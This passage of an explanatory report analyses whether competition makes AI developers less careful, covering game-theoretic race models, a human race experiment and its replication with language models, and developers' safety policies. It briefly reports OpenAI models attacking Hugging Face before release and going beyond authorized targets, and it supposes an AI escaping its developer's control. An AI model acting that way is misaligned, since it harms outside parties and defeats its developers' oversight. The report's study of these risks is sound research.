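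The Beijing start-up 01.AI made one of the better open-weight models of 2023, Yi-34B. In early 2025 it stopped training very large models and began helping companies use DeepSeek's instead. This made sense for a small company, which could now get a stronger model for free than it could afford to build. A successful follower can therefore drive other followers out of the market and also put pressure on the leaders.

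Other developers have stayed in but changed their minds about giving models away. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published an essay called "Open Source AI Is the Path Forward" in July 2024, but when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026, it did not release the weights and said only that it would eventually offer open versions. Baidu, a Chinese search company that had long defended closed models, released ERNIE 4.5 openly and cited DeepSeek as a reason. Alibaba has recently kept more of its best Qwen models closed. Many smaller companies build on Qwen, and they can keep using the versions they already have but can't count on getting the next one.

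## Mathematical models of a race between developers

A company may rush out a model because a rival has launched, and the rival may have decided to launch with that company in mind. Researchers model such cases with game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions. They look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone, as when two developers both skip two months of testing that each wanted to do.

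Economists and AI researchers have built several models of such races, and in all of them competition can make a company less careful than it would like to be. The models differ on whether more companies, more openness or better information about rivals makes things worse, mostly because they start from different assumptions. Their numbers illustrate arguments rather than forecast outcomes, because nobody has measured how much a real developer values being first.

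### Cutting safety to win

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, describe a simple race in which several teams try to build the first extremely powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.75, its AI has a 75 percent chance of working and a 25 percent chance of causing a disaster.

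A team's payoff is 1 if it builds a working AI, 0 if any team causes a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e measures hostility. At e = 0, a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping all safety adds only 1 to the score that decides the race, so carelessness rarely determines the winner when μ, the importance of skill, is large.

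Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows anybody's capability, including its own. (A team can know its budget and staff perfectly well and still have no idea how hard the AI is to build.) Both choose the same safety level s, so each wins half the time. Now one team considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε:

- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, because the AI works with probability s and the team then gets 1 instead of 1 − e. The gain is therefore ε × s × e/μ.
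- The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The loss is ε/2.

In equilibrium the gain and the loss are equal, so s = μ/(2e). With μ = 1.5 and e = 1, both teams choose a safety level of 0.75, and the chance of disaster is 25 percent.

With n teams, each would have won only one time in n, so its own carelessness hurts it less often. The loss shrinks to ε/n, and the safety level falls to μ/(n × e). Five teams would choose a safety level of 0.3, which makes the chance of disaster 70 percent.

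The table gives the chance of disaster at μ = 1.5 under three assumptions about what the teams know.

| | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

Hostility and extra teams raise the risk, and so, more surprisingly, does knowledge. A team that learns it is weak has little chance of winning through skill, so it cuts its safety. When all capabilities are public, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is ahead by a gap Δ and has chosen a safety level of s. To overtake it, the runner-up would have to lower its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, compared with s × (1 − e) if it let the leader win. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as s is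 no higher than Δ/e, so the leader sets s to Δ/e, or to full safety if Δ/e is above 1. With a gap of 0.2 and e = 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent.

In the last row of the table, however, full information is slightly safer than private information. Extra teams can also lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, because only weak teams then take risks, and the best of five is seldom weak. At μ = 5 and e = 0.5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3 percent to about 1 percent.

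The weakest assumption is that the highest score always wins, however small the lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022) relax it in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where a small lead only improves a team's odds. Public information about the teams' positions then leads rivals to cut more corners when they are close and fewer when they are far apart. It is more dangerous than private information only when a small lead almost guarantees a win, and is often safer otherwise.

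Emery and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. If a loser's AI can do harm as well, the race usually becomes more dangerous, because losers tend to cut the most corners on safety and each team is tempted to rely on the others' precautions.

### Dividing a fixed budget

Armstrong and colleagues leave out money, so a team can be as safe as it likes if it accepts a lower score. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead has each company divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves a company's chance of being first to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a broad range of mental work at least as well as people. Safety delays AGI but lowers the chance that it ends in catastrophe.

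They find that splitting the same total resources among more companies raises the risk, because each company then puts a larger share into speed. To see why in a simplified case, suppose a company's chance of being first equals its share of all the resources spent on speed, and the whole industry spends 40 units on speed. A company with no rivals would reach AGI sooner by moving one more unit from safety to speed, but it was already certain to be first. One of two equal companies would raise its chance from 20/40 to 21/41, a gain of 1.2 percentage points. One of four would go from 10/40 to 11/41, a gain of 1.8 points. In a crowded industry, a company's gain from speed comes mostly at its rivals' expense, so it has more reason to move resources from safety to speed.

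Building AGI has a positive expected value for the company that does it until the market becomes crowded beyond a critical size. The expected value then turns negative, but the companies race anyway.

A company can have reason to build AGI even if it expects to lose money by doing so. Suppose AGI would earn its builder $100 billion if it worked, but had a 30 percent chance of causing a catastrophe that cost every company $300 billion. The expected value of building it would be 0.7 × $100 billion − 0.3 × $300 billion, or −$20 billion. A company that dropped out while the others continued would still face the 30 percent chance of catastrophe but couldn't earn the $100 billion, so its expected loss would be $90 billion. Companies in that position, as Dziuda told UChicago Harris (2026), "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins." All of them would be better off if nobody built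 AGI. This could explain why some AI executives ask for regulation while investing billions in the race, since a rule that binds everyone also slows their rivals.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar result with a different method and calls the range of conditions that produce it the "suicide region". In this region, even an existential threat doesn't restrain companies, though well-designed legal liability can.

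The effect of limiting resources also depends on the critical size. More resources per company always bring AGI sooner. In a market below the critical size, they also make it safer, because companies can put more into safety as well as speed, but in a more crowded market they make it more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore increase the danger if there were only a few companies. A government could also lower the risk by entering the race with a cautious project, and a company that convincingly commits to caution can lead its rivals to slow down too.

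The comparison between few and many companies depends on the assumption that the industry's total resources are fixed. Of the model's assumptions, this one fits recent history least well. New companies often bring new resources. The money behind DeepSeek and Safe Superintelligence, for example, did not come from OpenAI's budget. The companies in the model also choose only once, so they cannot respond when a rival speeds up.

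### Racing ahead of safety research

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change their speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A company's capability, A, is its total past progress. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and public preparedness, rises at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both companies are at or below the threshold. If the more advanced company goes above it, both face a hazard, which is the yearly rate at which disaster occurs if none has happened yet. A disaster permanently ends both companies' profits. A pause doesn't remove the hazard at once, because the existing model stays dangerous until the threshold catches up with it.

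Until then, company i earns profits that grow with its own capability and shrink with that of its rival, j:

profit = e^(αAᵢ − βAⱼ), with α greater than β

(Here e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718.) The company's total payoff adds up its profits over all future time, t, after reducing them for delay and for the chance that disaster comes first:

payoff = ∫ e^(−rt) × (probability of no disaster before t) × (profit at t) dt

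The number r is the discount rate, the yearly reduction for having to wait.

Suppose r is 0.10, α is 0.08 and β is 0.03, and safety advances at half of full speed, so g is 0.5. When both companies race, their profits grow by α − β, or about 5 percent a year. When both pace themselves to stay exactly at the threshold, profits grow half as fast. Suppose also that the hazard above the threshold is a constant, λ, however far above it the companies are. For two companies that start level at the threshold with a yearly profit of 1, the payoffs are:

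pacing = 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.025) = 13.3

racing = 1 ÷ (0.10 − 0.05 + λ)

Racing adds 2.5 percentage points of growth a year but also adds a disaster hazard of λ. Joint pacing therefore has a higher payoff than joint racing once λ exceeds 0.025, or roughly a 2.5 percent chance of disaster each year.

| Hazard per year | Joint racing | Joint pacing | Possible equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 16.7 | 13.3 | Only racing |
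| 0.03 | 12.5 | 13.3 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.05 | 10.0 | 13.3 | Only pacing |

In the middle row, both companies would be better off pacing, but they can still get stuck in a race. If they are level and only one slows down, it falls behind without gaining any safety, because the danger depends on the more advanced model, which its rival is now building.

A company that is ahead can reduce the danger by itself for a while. Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety threshold and develops at half speed for two years while its rival catches up. It avoids two years of hazard but ends up with one unit less capability than it would have had, which lowers its later profits by about 8 percent. At a hazard of 0.03, it avoids about a 6 percent chance of disaster, so it prefers to race. At 0.05, it avoids about a 10 percent chance, so it prefers to slow down even against a rival that never stops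 racing, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. The general cutoffs are (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.025 and 0.04 in this example.

Between the cutoffs, the outcome depends on what the companies expect of each other. In the pacing equilibrium, a leader lets its rival catch up because it expects both to pace from then on. If it expected the rival to keep racing, it would only lose its lead by slowing down.

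Greater danger and faster safety research both help cooperation in this model. Faster safety research helps because companies give up less growth by staying safe. If safety advanced at 0.8 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.01 and 0.016, and only pacing would remain at a hazard of 0.03.

Cooperation can also come too late. At a hazard of 0.03, two evenly matched companies that are already above the threshold will pause only if safety research can catch up within about 15 months. If it would take longer, they would lose too much growth and face too much danger while waiting, so they would keep racing even in the pacing equilibrium.

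Hidden progress gives companies more reason to cheat. To model this, Fudenberg and Koh assume that a new model earns money, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only some time after its developer has built it. A company that secretly races during that time builds a lead before the rival can respond, and keeps it even if the rival then races too. With the numbers above, the companies can sustain pacing with a delay of up to about five years at a hazard of 0.03, but only up to 11 months at 0.026, just above the lower cutoff. So a few months of secrecy, roughly how long developers now keep new models internal, would matter only when the companies barely prefer pacing. An outside evaluator working inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting on unreleased models. Fudenberg and Koh suggest METR, a research organization that tests AI models, as an example.

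Unlike the companies in this model, real developers don't know exactly where the safety threshold is. They disagree about how dangerous the next AI model will be, and the optimists among them would race while the pessimists paced. The profit figures are also very modest for AI companies. If joint racing added 50 percent a year to profits instead of 5, the companies would prefer to pace only if the hazard exceeded 0.25 a year. (The discount rate would also have to be above 0.50 to keep the payoffs finite.) Because the companies count only their own lost profits, the public could want them to slow down long before the companies wanted to.

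### How much of the hurry comes from the prize?

In the last two models, a company speeds up partly to get ahead of its rivals and partly because the rivals share the danger it creates. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the two motives.

The players are three developers in a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses a constant share of its compute for research on capabilities. Safety research gets a fixed 5 percent, and customers get the rest. The developer's payoff is:

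payoff = (chance that no catastrophe occurs) × (reduction for finishing later) × (basic value + prize × chance of winning the prize)

In one model, the developer that finishes first is more likely to win the prize, but not certain to. A developer a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with one third if all three are level. A catastrophe at any of the three destroys everything for all of them. Slower development is safer because safety knowledge builds up over time, so developers are better prepared when they reach each level of capability.

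Gan asks how much one more month of delay would have to reduce the hazard before a developer accepted it. Under a common rule that sets the same research share for everyone, the delay costs a developer only 0.25 percent of later income, because it doesn't change anyone's odds of winning the prize. A developer that slows down alone also loses about 2.5 percent through worse odds, for a total of 2.75 percent. But when only one of three developers slows down, the hazard falls by a third as much as when all three do. A developer in the race would therefore slow down only if a month of industry-wide delay reduced the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75, or about 8.3 percentage points.

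| What drives the developers | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing: the contest and the shared hazard | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The shared hazard alone | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| The contest alone | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
| Neither: a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Under the common rule, developers reach the end in under six years even with a tiny research share, because their stock of compute doubles every six months.

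The common rule lowers the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. Removing the contest first accounts for 63 of those points, or 91 percent, but removing it after the shared hazard accounts for only 39 percent. The order matters because the effects of the two motives multiply. A developer that counts only a third of the danger gives three times as much weight to every advantage of speed, including better odds of winning the prize. Averaged over both orders, the contest accounts for 65 percent of the reduction.

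These inputs, including the 18 months, are illustrative. Gan took that figure and the 75 percent chance of catastrophe from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, then set the strength of the contest so that they would choose to do so. If a full-speed takeoff took 36 months, the common rule would extend it to 84. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the contest explains 44 percent of the difference on average, so the shared hazard matters more. For takeoffs shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest makes developers choose the assumed 50 percent.

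In Gan's model too, adding developers makes the race more dangerous. With two, the takeoff lasts about 28 months and the chance of catastrophe is 53 percent. With four or five, developers put all the compute they can into research, and the chance rises to 81 percent. For these figures, Gan assumes that a new developer changes everyone's incentives but adds no danger of its own if the share of compute used for research stays the same. If each developer does add its own danger, those shares can fall as more developers join, but the total risk still rises in every case he calculated, up to five developers.

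Restraint by a single developer lowers the chance of catastrophe only about a quarter as much as the common rule would. If one developer cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Spending more on safety also helps, but the developers offset part of the benefit by speeding up. If all three raise their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, they also raise their research share to 75 percent, and the chance of catastrophe is still 54 percent. Gan therefore expects the White House Accord, the voluntary safety commitments of September 2026, to have little effect on speed.

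The least realistic assumption is that income from customers doesn't count during the takeoff. Under the common rule, developers would have only slowly improving models to sell for almost six years. The calculation counts only the delay in the payoff as a loss, but investors would probably count the lost income too. If the rule may delay the end of the takeoff by at most a year, the takeoff lasts 30 months and the chance of catastrophe is 47 percent, much closer to the chance in the race than under the unlimited rule. The calculation also assumes that developers keep the same research share throughout, even if a rival is about to win.

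### When competition delays a release

In the models so far, competition gives companies a reason to hurry. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that it can also make them wait. Two companies each have a finished AI model that may be unsafe. Each company can release its model now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it first and then decide whether to release it. A company that releases an unsafe model pays for the damage and withdraws it. If only one company releases now and its model is safe, it keeps more than half of the market after the other enters.

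In the first case, tests are perfect and the two models are so similar that either both are safe or neither is. They have a 40 percent chance of being unsafe. Selling a safe model to the whole market earns 1 in each period, and selling an unsafe one loses 2. An early release therefore loses 0.2 on average in the first period (0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 2), while a free test would reveal any fault. The companies would earn the most in total if both waited.

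But if the first to release keeps 90 percent of the market later instead of 50 percent, being first is worth 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, which is more than the loss. Both companies then release early, whatever each expects the other to do. If the first keeps only 80 percent, being first is worth 0.18, which is too little to justify releasing alone. But two companies that release together split the market, so each loses only 0.1 at first. Each therefore releases early if it expects the other to, and waits if it expects the other to wait. Choi and colleagues call the outcome in which both release early a race to the bottom driven by the "fear of missing out".

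In the next case, the tests are less reliable and catch only 70 percent of unsafe models. The chance that the models are unsafe is 45 percent, and the first company to release keeps 60 percent of the market. The table shows what one company earns on average over the two periods.

| | Rival releases now | Rival waits |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Wait and test | 0.22 | 0.05 |

Each company does better by waiting, whether its rival releases or waits. If the rival releases, a company that waited learns whether its own model is safe without having to release it. Both therefore wait and earn 0.05 each, although each would earn 0.10 if both released now.

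That delay is bad for the companies but could be good for everyone else. A release that serves as a test exposes the public to the fault, and the companies pay only for the damage the law requires them to cover. If an accident would do much more harm than they would have to pay for, society is usually better off when both companies wait.

The result depends on the assumption that if a model turns out to be unsafe in the first period, withdrawing it ends the harm. This assumption is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not for open weights that people have already copied or for an AI that has escaped its developer's control.

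### Where the models disagree

| | More companies | More information or openness |
|---|---|---|
| Armstrong and colleagues | Usually more dangerous | Knowing capabilities raises the risk |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | More dangerous, with a fixed total budget | Not a main subject |
| Fudenberg and Koh | Always two | Seeing unreleased progress can sustain pacing |
| Gan | More dangerous in the cases calculated | Sharing all findings at once ends the race |
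| Choi and colleagues | Always two | A rival's release can reveal risks, so companies may wait for it |

The models disagree little about the effect of the number of companies, though only three of the five vary it. Extra companies help only when they make a strong and therefore careful team more likely to win, as in one case of Armstrong and colleagues. None of these models gives much weight to the ordinary benefits of competition, such as lower prices, so their results aren't an argument for a monopoly.

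The models reach different conclusions about information mostly because they differ in what companies can do with it. In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams choose their level of safety once. News that a rival is close can frighten them into choosing less safety, but they can't use it to hold the rival to a promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to each other, so each can pace itself as long as it sees the other doing the same. A monthly report that two developers are nearly level could therefore be harmful if they have no understanding with each other, but could make such an understanding work if they have one.

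In Gan's model, developers do more than let rivals watch their work. They immediately publish every finding about capabilities, so nobody can get ahead, and each developer's research raises the danger for all of them. Both motives for racing disappear, and developers slow to the pace of the common rule. Today's open-weight releases are far from this, because they come after the work is done and leave the publisher a head start. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, who could use the published findings without publishing their own.

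Companies that copy from each other's papers and answers may build models with the same faults. Choi and colleagues find that this similarity makes a race to the bottom more likely, because two similar models are more often both safe, which gives each company a reason to release first and keep the other out. When tests are poor, though, similarity also gives companies more reason to wait and learn from each other's accidents.

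The results of several of these models depend heavily on the value of being first. If Gan halves the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, the takeoff lasts 29 months instead of 18 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 49 percent. Doubling the effect raises the chance to 81 percent. The predicted risk therefore depends on whether leads in AI keep disappearing within months or begin to grow. Experiments can test whether people playing such games race as the equations predict, but the experimenter sets the prize, so the experiments cannot show how much being first is worth in AI.

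## Evidence on whether competition makes developers less careful

People who say that competition makes AI developers less careful are usually making three claims: that developers feel pressure to keep up, that the pressure changes their decisions about safety, and that those decisions lead to more harm. A company can feel the pressure without changing its safety decisions, and skipping a test does no harm if the test would have found nothing. The price cuts of autumn 2026 are good evidence of pressure, but they don't show whether developers tested their models less or whether anyone was hurt.

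### A race between paired players

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people race each other for money. They recruited players through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and analyzed the choices of 338 of them. Each player ran an imaginary company with one rival. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choices. After the fifth round, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

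Unsafe development also paid better in every round, whatever the rival did. The table shows one player's earnings per round, in points worth two pence each.

| | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player chooses Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player chooses Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player who was ahead at the end won another 100 points, and players who tied got 50 each. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

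Before collecting data, the researchers registered two main predictions: that players would choose Unsafe less often in the 90 percent group than in the 60 percent group, and that people who took bigger risks in a separate gambling task would choose it more often. Both predictions failed. Players in both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time, and their gambling choices didn't predict how they played. The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the first players behaved. That group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, so players did respond to risk, but they were about as careful at 60 percent as at 90 percent.

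The prize may explain why the higher maximum made so little difference. In a race of nine rounds, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one player chooses Unsafe once and the other doesn't respond, the first finishes half a step ahead and wins the whole prize. Even in the 90 percent group, that single choice carries only a 10 percent risk of a setback and raises the player's expected earnings to about 99 points, compared with 103 in the 60 percent group.

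Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for patterns they hadn't predicted. The clearest was that players tended to choose Unsafe after their rival had done so. The odds were about 2.3 times as high, which would turn a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe into a 70 percent chance. Some of this may come from pairs who were reckless throughout, not from players reacting to each other. In the statistical model that the researchers had registered in advance, which allows for differences between pairs, the link is weaker and has a p-value of 0.057. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were really none, and researchers usually want it to be below 0.05.)

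The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. The p-value is 0.048 if the analysis accounts for each player's first move and 0.113 if it doesn't. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimate is slightly in the opposite direction, with more Unsafe play among those who were ahead. The researchers warn that these results don't establish cause and effect, and a pattern found in a search like this needs a new experiment to confirm it.

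Every player raced a rival for the same prize, so the experiment can't show how careful people would have been without competition, which would be the most useful comparison. It does show that many people will take a large risk to win a race, and it suggests that they take risks in response to a rival's risk-taking.

In the game, a setback hurts only the player who took the risk, yet players still chose Unsafe more than half the time. A real developer has even less reason to be careful, because its customers and the public bear part of the loss from an accident. Being careful also protects a real developer less than it protects a player, because a rival's accident can still harm the developer.

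Other features of the game probably exaggerate the problem. Players who lost the race couldn't suffer a setback, so someone who expected to lose risked nothing by choosing Unsafe, whereas a real company in third place can still be sued. Players also knew that their choices couldn't injure anybody, and some would surely have been more careful if lives had been at stake, though a prize larger than £2 might have made them less careful. The 56 percent figure therefore can't be used to estimate how often companies cut corners.

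### The same game played by language models

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the game, each against a copy of itself. Before each choice, a prompt gave the model the maximum risk, the state of the race and the previous round's moves. Separate software calculated the results. The table shows how often six of the models and the human players chose Unsafe in the first five rounds.

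| Player | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models.

People differed from each other far more than most models varied from game to game. Pham and colleagues sorted the games into 11 common patterns of play. People showed all 11, but every game by Claude Opus 5 fit one of two. That model chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 percent and almost never when it was 90 percent. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but about half of its games fit none of the patterns.

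The best predictor of a player's next move also varied between models. For people and Claude Sonnet 5, it was the rival's last move. For GPT-5-nano it was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the maximum risk.

Instructions had a very strong effect on the models. In a separate test, the prompt described the company's executive as anything from very cautious to very fond of risk. Changing the description from very cautious to very fond of risk raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, willingness to gamble had almost no connection with Unsafe play.

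It is unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked this in detail only for a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, which wasn't among the seven. It answered 97 percent of the questions about the rules correctly but worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22 percent of the time. When the letters P and Q replaced the words Safe and Unsafe, its choices depended partly on which letter meant Safe. The results are a reason for caution when simulating an AI race with language models, but they aren't evidence about the executives who decide when to release a model.

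### Safety rules that depend on rivals

The developers' own safety rules are closer to real decisions. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which covers severe risks, bars the company from releasing a model whose dangerous capabilities reach the level "High" until safeguards have reduced the risk enough. In April 2025 OpenAI added that if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements." It would first have to confirm that the situation had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Critics objected to the clause at the time, according to Fortune (2025).

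There is a case for such a clause. If a rival releases a model that will explain how to make a dangerous virus, people who want that information can get it there, so a strict filter on OpenAI's model prevents less harm than before but still annoys biologists with legitimate questions. However, if several companies had clauses like this, each could relax its rules because another did. Even if every company stayed a little stricter than the least careful one, that company would lead the others to lower their standards.

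In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. By August it was preparing a new version, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), which may not keep the clause. The clause shows that OpenAI expected pressure from less careful rivals, but not that it ever gave in to that pressure. OpenAI has to announce any adjustment publicly, so outsiders should find out if it does give in.

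Anthropic has changed its rules because of competition. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set out the protections the company would need at each level of capability. Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't provide them, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It replaced that policy on February 24, 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

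Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for. It therefore dropped its promise because of what rivals might do.

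This is the most direct public evidence that competition has changed a safety decision, since one of the company's founders gave competition as the reason. But companies may find it easier to blame their rivals than to admit that a promise had become too burdensome to keep. Anthropic also had other reasons for the rewrite, such as having found fixed lists of protections too rigid. The new policy also added some duties, including regular reports on the risks of the company's models, which outside experts are meant to review.

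Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still the current version when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. Three of its commitments depend on competitors:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until the lead is gone |
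| All competitors that have or will soon have such a model can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed their protections, and delay as needed to do so |
| A competitor has a much better protection that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

"Highly capable" means roughly that AI could replace all of Anthropic's researchers or has doubled the pace of AI progress. On November 10, Anthropic announced that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably did not meet it.

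The announcement alone doesn't oblige Anthropic to delay. OpenAI and Google are so close behind that Anthropic could hardly show that neither will soon have a similar model. If even one competitor with such a model has poor safeguards, the commitment to match the others doesn't apply either. Anthropic has therefore promised no delay when its rivals are close and at least one is careless, which is the situation its policy describes as a danger. It can still choose to wait, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced a delay in training Anthropic's next model.

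In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word when it rewrote its commitment, and that if Anthropic can't make such a commitment, other companies have little reason to. The change also makes cooperation harder, because a rival that might be willing to slow down if Anthropic did now has to consider that Anthropic may rewrite its next promise too.

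### Shorter reviews and late reports

Rules meant to be triggered by test results matter less if a company rushes the tests. In April 2025, The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated testing let it strike "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness.

That could be true. If software can run 10,000 dangerous questions through a model overnight, a review can be shorter than it was in 2023 and still cover more. But automation does little to speed up searching for unknown dangers or testing agents on long jobs. To judge OpenAI's answer, outsiders would need to know which tests it dropped and whether serious faults that a longer review would have caught appeared after release.

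Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, which describes the safety tests, about three weeks later. Google called the first release experimental. Until the card came out, people were using the model without being able to read the test results, though the delay doesn't mean that Google had skipped the tests.

Both cases are consistent with competition changing decisions, because rivals were launching new models at the time. But a company might have made the same decisions without any rivals, because it had become more confident in its tests or wanted the income sooner.

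### Companies that chose caution

According to The Next Web, Moonshot deliberately weakened Kimi K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks from its training data to limit misuse. The model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, which doubled its failure rate. Moonshot is a start-up that competes with much richer companies, so one might have expected it to avoid any loss in performance.

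Moonshot probably lost few sales by this decision, however. The previous Kimi model had scored 33 percent on the same test, so customers still got a big improvement, and most of them don't buy a model to break into computers. Moonshot also publishes its weights, so it can't withdraw a model once criminals have started to use it. Its decision shows that a developer under pressure can still choose caution, but not that it would do so if it stood to lose a large share of its sales.

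Customers can reward caution too. A bank that lets an agent move money wants it to stop when it is unsure, and will pay more for a model that rarely does something nobody asked for. This may be one reason OpenAI worked to stop its models from going beyond their authorized targets, although the Hugging Face attack had given it other reasons. Competition works less well at preventing harm to people other than the customer, because the bank gains nothing if the same model refuses to help somebody else make a poison.

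Legal liability can fill part of that gap. In the earlier example, the company that released its model immediately after a rival's launch would have waited another week if it had been liable for the harm to other people. But liability works only if the victims can prove who caused the damage and the company can afford to pay, and no company could pay for a catastrophe that killed a million people.

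### Does the hurry cause more harm?

It is much harder to show that hurried decisions have caused harm. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face before OpenAI had released them, so a rushed launch can't have been the cause. Pressure to develop quickly may have led OpenAI to contain the models poorly, but confirming that would require knowing how OpenAI would have tested them without rivals.

Accident counts alone can't establish whether competition makes developers less careful, because AI is also spreading and becoming more capable. If three times as many people use a model and accidents double, accidents per user fall by a third. Comparing a company's hurried launches with its unhurried ones would be more useful, but that requires knowing how long the company tested each model and what went wrong afterward. Companies seldom publish both.

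Without such data, some researchers have surveyed experts. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and can then change their answers. The 272 participants rated 24 risks in late 2025. "Competitive dynamics" scored 3.49 out of 5 for severity, level with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks at the top of the list. On average, the experts gave it a 16.6 percent chance of leading to a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments carried on as before.

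That number measures what experts believe, and its meaning depends on the survey's wording. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, and the second threshold is much lower. Its definition of competitive dynamics covered rivalry between countries as well as companies, and already included the claim that racing increases the risk of unsafe releases, so the survey didn't test whether experts agreed with that claim. When all the participants picked the three risks that worried them most, competition was not among the five chosen most often. The experts also thought that practical, affordable measures by companies and governments would cut the chance of a catastrophe to about 7 percent, but each had to imagine what those measures would be.

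## Attempts to slow the race

In late 2025, the surveyed experts judged how much practical measures could reduce the danger, but those measures were still hypothetical. In the year since, OpenAI has twice stopped part of its training, Anthropic has postponed its next model, and several governments have drawn up commitments or bills. Most of these steps make development safer but don't slow it much.

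### What a slowdown has to solve

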